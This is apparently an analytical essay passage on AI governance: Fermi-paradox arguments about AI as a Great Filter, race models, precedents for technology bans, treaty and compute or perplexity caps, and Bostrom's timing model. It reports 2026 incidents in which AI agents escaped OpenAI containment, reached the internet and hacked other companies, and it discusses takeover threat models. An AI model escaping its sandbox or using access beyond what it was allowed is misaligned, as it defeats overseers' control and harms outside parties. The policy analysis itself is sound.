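The Self-Indication Assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Even if all the other evidence favoured extreme difficulty by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted the assumption should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. It seems odd that anyone could learn so much about biology without examining biological evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some readers will reject the assumption for this reason.

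Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, our existence alone isn't evidence that intelligence evolves easily, but other facts about life on Earth are. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line split about 100 million years ago, are also clever. Our existence required intelligent ancestors but not intelligent octopuses, so octopuses are evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a clever animal without extraordinary luck.

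It is uncertain how often human-level intelligence would evolve elsewhere. Nervous systems evolved only once, so they may have needed enormous luck, and no other surviving species has reached human-level intelligence. The absence of other such species may matter less than it seems, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from doing so.

The timing of evolution gives another clue, which the economist Robin Hanson explains with an analogy to locks. Someone has one hour to open several locks by trial and error, and you hear about the attempt only if it succeeds. Some locks would normally take an hour, others a hundred hours or a million years. In successful attempts, these hard locks all take about the same time on average, because an attempt that spent longer on any of them would have failed. About the same amount of time is also left at the end. You can therefore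 estimate how many hard locks there were, but not how hard they were.

Earth has perhaps 1.1 billion habitable years left out of about 5.5 billion. If evolving intelligence had required many hard steps, it would usually have taken until closer to the end of that period. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The same model implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. So the evolution of apes into engineers probably didn't require a long series of improbable events. But a single earlier step, such as the origin of life, could be so improbable that it happened only once in the observable universe.

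### Garrett's explanation of the silent sky

If machine civilisations are common and last for billions of years, it is strange that astronomers haven't found any. A civilisation able to travel between stars could colonise the galaxy in a few million years, far less than the ages Dick discusses. People call this puzzle the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was. Many writers use the term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents dead matter from developing into a visible, expanding civilisation.

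In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the radio astronomer Garrett (2024) proposes that AI is this filter. He argues that AI can improve very quickly because it depends mainly on computation, whereas settling another planet means overcoming limits of energy, materials and biology. A civilisation will therefore probably face superintelligence while all its members still live on one planet. AI-controlled weapons might start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might release an engineered virus. Garrett estimates that civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years once they become detectable.

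He then uses the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, *N*, by multiplying the rate of star formation by a series of fractions and by the average lifetime *L* in years. With optimistic values for the fractions, *N* is about 0.01 × *L*. A lifetime of 100 to 200 years gives only one or two civilisations in the galaxy at any time, so it isn't surprising that we haven't heard from any.

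Garrett's calculation shows that short lifetimes would explain the silence, but not that lifetimes are short. He notes that biologists often prefer values many orders of magnitude lower for how often life and intelligence arise. Suppose the three fractions for life, intelligence and technology multiply to one in ten million instead of his one in ten. Even if each civilisation lasted ten million years, the calculation would then give only 0.1 civilisations at any one time, compared with his one or two.

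It is also hard to blame AI in particular for the absence of visible civilisations, because a superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist and could expand and be visible. Garrett writes that a postbiological civilisation would be especially well suited to exploring space. He takes the absence of such civilisations as further evidence of a filter, but that filter would have to destroy the machines as well, which a nuclear war might do but a biological virus would not.

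Perhaps the machines survive but stay out of sight. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* suggests that they might lose the drive to expand, since evolution gave that drive to biological creatures. Kent (2011), in *Too Damned Quiet?*, points out that any intelligent species might reasonably keep quiet if it feared who might be listening. By contrast, *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that the danger Garrett describes is real, but argues that it is hard to explain why a civilisation with advanced AI and automated industry would not send out at least some inconspicuous probes. The paper rejects the view, which it finds in a 2026 article by Popov, that rational machines would not expand at all. Whether travel is rational depends on a machine's goals, and a machine that wanted to preserve knowledge or observe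 rare living planets would have good reason to travel.

These explanations work only if they apply to almost every civilisation. If 99 per cent of a million civilisations destroyed themselves or hid, ten thousand would remain, and one expanding civilisation might be enough to fill the galaxy.

### Perhaps nobody is there

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that our failure to detect other civilisations needs no special explanation. They think the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each term of the Drake equation when the true values are extremely uncertain.

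"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses an example with nine invented factors that multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at a star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If all nine equal the average, 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor varies across its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make life very rare.

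Sandberg and colleagues then did the same for the real equation. They drew one value at random for each term from scientists' published estimates, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. The median result was 100 civilisations in the galaxy and the mean was 53 million. Yet there was a 30 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, and a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. They add that scientists probably understate how uncertain the origin of life is.

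They conclude that our failure to detect alien civilisations is no reason to be pessimistic about humanity's survival. This removes the astronomical support for Garrett's proposal, but it doesn't show that AI is safe, since the dangers he describes on Earth don't depend on whether aliens exist.

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, think that other civilisations exist but are too far away for us to see. They begin by asking why humanity appeared so early. If life needs several hard steps, it is much more likely to complete them on planets that last a very long time, and some small stars will shine for trillions of years. They calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

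Hanson and colleagues propose that "loud" civilisations, which expand fast and visibly change the space they occupy, are filling up the universe. Any other civilisation has to evolve in a region before they reach it. We don't see loud civilisations because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light, so they have already reached most of the places from which they would be visible. Using a model with three parameters, the researchers estimate that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

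The model makes Garrett's picture harder to believe, though it doesn't require the expanders to be machines. If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, then the more often this happens, the fewer quiet ones there can be. The chance of a quiet civilisation becoming loud would have to be below about one in ten thousand for even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy, and below about one in ten million for another to be active now, even if quiet civilisations last a million years on average. Hanson and colleagues point out that odds this low would be bad news for humanity's future.

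The estimates depend on the premise that humanity appeared early. It may not have, if planets around small stars are uninhabitable, perhaps because of stellar flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that this objection assumes advanced life can arise only in conditions much like Earth's.

The lack of any sign of other civilisations might be evidence against superintelligence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, we should expect civilisations like ours to be common and something to stop them later. Shulman and Bostrom cite Katja Grace's argument that advanced AI would make interstellar travel easier, so if nobody travels between stars, perhaps nobody builds AI that powerful. They think the argument may fail because the same assumption also makes it likely that we are living in a computer simulation.

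### How much one civilisation can tell us

Humanity's progress in AI is better evidence about other civilisations than the evolution of human intelligence is. We could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, but we could have found that people had lost interest in building machines smarter than themselves, or had banned the attempt a century ago. On this question, humanity is therefore closer to a fair sample of civilisations.

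A sample of one can show that something isn't extremely rare, but not that it is universal. Suppose you have no idea what proportion of technological civilisations try to build machines smarter than themselves, so you treat every proportion from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. Learning that humanity is trying lowers the probability that fewer than 5 per cent of civilisations try from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. It raises the probability that more than 95 per cent try only from 5 per cent to just under 10 per cent.

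Even this may be too generous. Humanity has not yet built a superintelligence, so it is only an example of a civilisation that tries to. And people may think seriously about the question only once they are close to building the machines, in which case humanity isn't a fair sample after all.

It is therefore reasonable to guess that interest in building smarter machines isn't peculiar to humans. But the claim that every lasting civilisation builds them is far too uncertain to show that humanity must do so. Whether people can hold back depends on things we can study much more directly, such as how many companies and states can build such machines and whether anyone can stop them from doing so.

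## Proposals to ban, pause or cap superintelligence

People who doubt that any civilisation could decline to build superintelligence usually point to competition. The political scientist Allan Dafoe develops a version of this argument in his writing on technological determinism, the view that technology shapes societies more than they shape it. He thinks the view is roughly right at some scales and wrong at others. A village can reject the tractor and carry on much as before, but a great power that rejects gunpowder may lose its territory to one that doesn't. Over centuries and continents, the societies that remain are therefore mostly those that adopted whatever made them rich and strong. Dafoe calls this mechanism military–economic adaptationism.

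Japan illustrates both halves of the argument. Its Tokugawa rulers restricted guns for more than two centuries, while they had no serious rival at home and kept most foreigners out. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades Japan had a modern army.

*Technological Change and the International System*, a statistical study of the past 200 years, found that states adopted technology faster when power was spread among more countries. Milner and Solstad attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion by states that are ahead of them.

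All this evidence concerns technologies that helped whoever adopted them. If a superintelligence escaped its makers' control, the state that built it would gain nothing, so competition would not favour builders. But a government that wrongly expected to keep control would still race to build one.

### How a race erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such a race could make even careful developers reckless. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winning team's safety level.

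Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's abilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The runner-up gains by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses no more safety than that. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance is 60 per cent, and at 0.2 the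 leader can take full precautions.

Extra teams raise the risk of disaster because they shrink the leader's lead. If each team's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second best by an average of a third when there are two teams and a tenth when there are nine. With total enmity, going from two teams to nine raises the average chance of disaster from 67 to 90 per cent.

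Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. If two bitter rivals know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50 per cent chance of disaster instead of 67 per cent.

The model treats safety purely as a disadvantage, which Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, disputes. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which recruits choose the more responsible company and its rivals then copy the practices that attracted them. This probably works for precautions that require little time or money. The argument is less convincing for precautions that delay a company by months, which are the kind the model is about. The teams in the model also can't make agreements or inspect one another, and most of the proposals below are meant to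 make both possible.

### When people have held back

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the new microbes could spread disease. Researchers complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter containment for riskier work. By 1978 researchers had engineered bacteria to make human insulin.

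The pause held because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public funding, and everyone expected to start again soon. It is a good precedent for stopping briefly to write safety rules, but it is weak evidence on whether a permanent ban would hold, since Berg's group wanted the technology to go ahead.

Human reproductive cloning is a better precedent for lasting restraint, as nobody has ever publicly shown a cloned child. Dolly the sheep, born in 1996, was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning people, although a 2005 United Nations declaration against it isn't binding and the United States has no federal ban.

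Laws against human cloning were easier to uphold because cloning was dangerous for the child, most infertile couples had other options, and a country full of clones would have no advantage over its neighbours. The Chinese researcher He Jiankui broke the related rule against editing the genes of future children. In 2018 he announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had altered as embryos, and a court later sent him to prison. Other Chinese scientists reported cloning monkeys the same year, so the technology kept improving even though people chose not to clone humans.

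Biological weapons are the most worrying precedent, because states had military reasons to want them. The convention that bans them took effect in 1975 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001.

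Even so, no major power has openly used biological weapons in war since, partly because they are slow and unpredictable and can infect the side that uses them. States with nuclear weapons also had little need for biological ones.

People would give up more by banning superintelligence than they did in any of these cases, because even systems well short of it are extremely valuable to companies and armies, and every improvement on the way earns money. A breach could also matter far more. He Jiankui's experiment affected a few children, but a single secret project that built a superintelligence might end the ban for everyone.

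AI is easier to control than germ weapons in one respect, because large data centres are hard to hide. Each uses as much electricity as a town, whereas a germ-weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine laboratory. Most advanced chips come from a single Taiwanese manufacturer, which relies on machines that only one Dutch company makes. Inspectors could count these chips, at least for as long as building dangerous AI takes a lot of them.

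### The arithmetic of a permanent ban

If a ban has the same chance *p* of failing every year, the probability that it survives *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᵗ.

| Chance of failure each year | Survives 20 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.01% | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If a ban has the same chance of failing each year, however small, the probability that it survives approaches zero as the years go by. This is the mathematical basis for the belief that superintelligence is only a matter of time. A ban that is 99.9 per cent reliable each year will more likely than not fail within seven centuries, a short time for a civilisation that might last for millions of years.

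The conclusion depends on the yearly risk of the ban failing staying above some fixed level greater than zero. Suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, as institutions settle and people lose interest. The yearly risks then add up to about 2 per cent, so the ban has about a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever. A slower decline can also be enough in practice. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the ban is certain to fail eventually, but it has an 87 per cent chance of surviving a million years.

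The yearly risk that a ban fails could also rise. Bostrom's completion conjecture suggests that general progress would keep making a forbidden technology easier to develop. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and doubles every twenty years, the probability that the ban lasts a century is about 0.41, compared with 0.90 if the risk stays constant. Whether a ban can last indefinitely therefore depends on whether enforcement improves faster than the technology spreads, which no formula can determine.

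Nobody knows the annual risk that a ban would fail, and this uncertainty makes a ban more likely to last for long periods than the average risk implies. If risks of 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent are equally likely, a ban has an 18 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, almost all of it from the possibility that the risk is 0.1 per cent. A constant risk of 0.55 per cent, the average of the two, would give it a 0.4 per cent chance. A century without a failure would also raise the probability that the risk is the lower one from 50 to 71 per cent.

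Most people who now propose banning superintelligence want the ban to last long enough for people to learn how to build it safely. If a ban had a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, it would have about an 82 per cent chance of lasting twenty years.

### Bans by treaty

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably and the public strongly supports it. Thousands of people signed within two days, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the entrepreneur Richard Branson, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and several winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»*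 (Alvy, 2025), a post on a Spanish technology blog, compared the idea to banning rain in the rainy region of Galicia.

The joke assumes that superintelligence is inevitable, which is what it needs to prove. Rain falls on Galicia whatever Galicians want, but superintelligence won't arrive unless people pay for it and build it. A fairer criticism of the statement is that the signatories didn't say who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how anyone would stop a government that ignored the prohibition.

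The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the institute, had already suggested one. In *Chapter 8* of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued that human-level AI is not inevitable and described how to prevent it. His plan includes a legal cap of 10²⁷ operations on the computing power used to train any one model. By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the cap would have allowed them, including some that advanced the frontier.

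Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a much stricter limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Anyone who owns more than about sixteen top-end AI chips would have to let them be monitored. People could keep using today's safe applications.

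A limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the limit in less than seven years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. This would close the gap in principle, but it is probably the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can't track ideas the way they can count chips.

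MIRI argues that such intrusive surveillance is worth accepting because the alternative is worse. According to its *Summary* (2026), if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent would weigh the surveillance very differently.

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the same case to a wide audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they offer as an illustration. They note that they are neither policymakers nor experts in international law, and expect that in practice its contents would be divided among several treaties. Yudkowsky has argued since 2023 that states must be willing to destroy a rogue data centre from the air, even in a non-signatory country, because he believes one violation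 could kill everyone. But such a threat could itself start a war, particularly if intelligence services misjudged what a building was for.

Misjudgement is a serious problem for any such treaty. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, models his proposal on arms-control agreements but concedes that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. This is harder than identifying missiles, because the same chips can run a hospital's chatbot or train its dangerous successor.

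Scher and colleagues also admit that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist. The nearest thing so far is a modest effort by the White House, noted by Amodei, to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Caps measured by perplexity

By the autumn of 2026, some people inside the industry also wanted limits. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how AI agents got loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that many people were thinking about the incident at an October conference in Berkeley, where laboratory executives and officials discussed limiting how intelligent a model may be.

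Capping intelligence requires a way to measure it. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, a model learns from text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Researchers then test it on text it hasn't seen and record the probability *p* it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −log *p* is the log-perplexity, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone guessing between two equally likely options.

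overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main scores from OpenAI's tests on its own code.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity, with natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

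A limit based on perplexity would be hard to set, partly because the differences in score look tiny. The score fell by less than a quarter between the first ChatGPT and models that produced major new mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A regulator would therefore have to choose a number without knowing which abilities would appear just past it.

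Mowshowitz welcomes the measure but sees two problems. Perplexity captures only pretraining, so it misses what a model gains from later training and from reasoning at length before it answers. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and was far more capable, but their scores were similar. A cap set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Scores also depend on how a company splits text into tokens and on the text it tests with, so a 0.76 at OpenAI might not be comparable to a 0.76 at Google.

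A limit based on perplexity still has an advantage over a cap on computing power, because perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as bigger computers. Aguirre's cap did not cover the models of 2026 because it did not account for better algorithms.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they wrote that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to set such limits. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes their two principles: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed each threshold.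 The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

This proposal would limit the speed of progress but eventually permit superintelligence. Altman and Brockman didn't say what the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Perplexity also can't show how far a model exceeds people, because it measures how well the model predicts the next token. A model can be much better at that than a mathematician and still be worse at mathematics.

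Altman and Brockman want the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September because an agent had escaped from a sealed test environment. The company says the pause set it back against its rivals, which fits the race model well. The model also suggests a danger in OpenAI's later decision to publish the scores. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and in the model such knowledge makes everyone less careful. Published scores could still make the race safer if they allowed companies to hold one another to a limit, but until there is a limit, they mostly show each company how close its rivals are.

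### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, which was mainly meant to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. The announcement, which StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, describes the delay as very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

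Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay to Anthropic's large training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than six weeks because only the large training run stops. Anthropic's researchers keep looking for better methods in the meantime, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than a November run would have.

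Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. This approach targets the feedback loop in which models help build better models, and it seems to have more effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the idea through the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait again, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

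These figures come from one model of a process nobody has seen run to completion, so the exact numbers of days deserve little weight. But the delay is short because the research behind training continues during the pause, and that reason doesn't depend on the model's details.

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that the measures he proposes wouldn't add that much time. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that it can be built safely.

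Lifland disagrees mainly about how long safety will take. He thinks it will need many years of slower progress, and Amodei himself estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. With that lead, the United States might just manage a year of extra safety work on its own, but five years of work would far outlast the lead. Lifland would therefore have American companies pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would have them resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

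## Bostrom's calculation of when to build superintelligence

Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time safety work needs, but waiting longer could also mean more deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might save most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs those deaths against the risk that the machines kill everyone.

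Bostrom rejects other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because not building it isn't safe either. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he replies that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too. He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation might kill the patient, but without one, a small daily risk of death adds up until the patient dies anyway. Whether and when to operate depends on how dangerous the operation is, whether a better surgeon will be available soon, and how good life would be afterwards.

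Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and counts only people alive today. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status.

### Now or never

In the simplest version, people either launch a superintelligence immediately or never do. Without one, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 per cent a year. If that risk stayed constant, a person would live for about 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

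Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. More generally, let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 98.6 per cent.

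The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. Bostrom concedes he chose 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, but a larger number would change little, since the threshold is already about 97 per cent and can't exceed 100.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader pointed out that a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone gives the same life expectancy as killing 97 per cent of people for certain and letting the rest live for 1,400 years. Almost everybody would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97 per cent risk acceptable, only shown that life expectancy rises at any risk below it. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to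 advance, and that it leaves the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. His defence of the arithmetic is fair, but it also means that life expectancy alone can't settle whether to launch.

### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make the machines safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p*₀e^(−*rt*). Someone alive today can then expect to live for

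E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

more years. The first term covers life before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and by the years that would follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens as soon as the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

With 40 years left on average, a person has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in any given year. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 50 per cent, waiting a year lowers it by 5 percentage points, which is well worth a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch. Waiting isn't worth it if the risk is 10 per cent, because a year lowers it by only 1 point. The break-even point is a risk of about 19 per cent.

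| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

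(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4, a misprint that a reader found by redoing the calculation.)

The longest waits mostly come from a high starting risk and fairly slow progress on controlling the machines. If progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes small and there is no reason to keep waiting. If there is hardly any progress, waiting barely reduces the risk and people die in the meantime, so it is better to launch at once. This second result is rather alarming, because it means the less researchers learn about control, the sooner they should take the gamble.

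The case for launching early weakens if people care less about years that are further away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now. The prospect of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 present years, and the prospect of 40 about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 97 to 44 per cent. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and no safety progress, the best choice switches from launching immediately to never launching. With safety progress of 1 per cent a year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years. Discounting matters much less when progress is faster. With progress of 10 per cent a year, the best wait grows only from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

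If life after the launch would be twice as good as life now, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. But few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot. Bostrom allows for this aversion to risk with a standard formula from health economics, in which each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many, and the wait rises to 8.4 years. The launch would then still have about a 21 per cent chance of killing everyone.

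### A pause just before deployment

Bostrom expects safety work to progress fastest just after human-level AI becomes available, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for five more years, and 2 per cent a year after that.

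If such a system existed today with a 20 per cent risk, 1.3 years of work at the slower of the two middle rates would reduce the risk to about 10.5 per cent. Another five years would reduce it only to about 8 per cent. Bostrom calculates that the best pause in this case is 1.3 years. The best pause is the same if the risk starts at 50 per cent, but the risk at launch would then be about 26 per cent.

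Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the capability, then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. If human-level AI would otherwise take five years to arrive and the risk is 20 per cent, the best policy in his model is to get it immediately, were that possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. This is close to the opposite of Lifland's advice to stop AI research as soon as possible.

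If people could test how risky a system is, they wouldn't need to fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom models a series of tests, each of which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk, so a system with a 20 per cent risk passes each test four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another, they shorten the pause by two years because people can launch earlier when the results are good.

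The plan assumes that developers can have the capability without yet facing most of the danger. Bostrom acknowledges that a single moment of launch is a simplification and that there may be no such moment, but the simplification favours his advice. The agents that got loose inside OpenAI did harm before anyone had decided to launch a superintelligence. A company with human-level AI would also have to avoid using it to build something more capable, or the system it was testing would soon be out of date. If containment fails during the pause, moving fast to reach that stage only makes the disaster happen sooner.

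Bostrom also warns that a badly managed pause could backfire. If people pause too early and nothing happens, they may be unwilling to pause again when it matters. Chips and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, making progress explosive when the pause ends. Or the pause might never end, because the people in charge are always ones who can wait a little longer. He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, since nobody has to enforce it and it ends when a rival catches up. Leads are now only a few months, but he estimates those would be the most productive months for safety work.

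### Old and young

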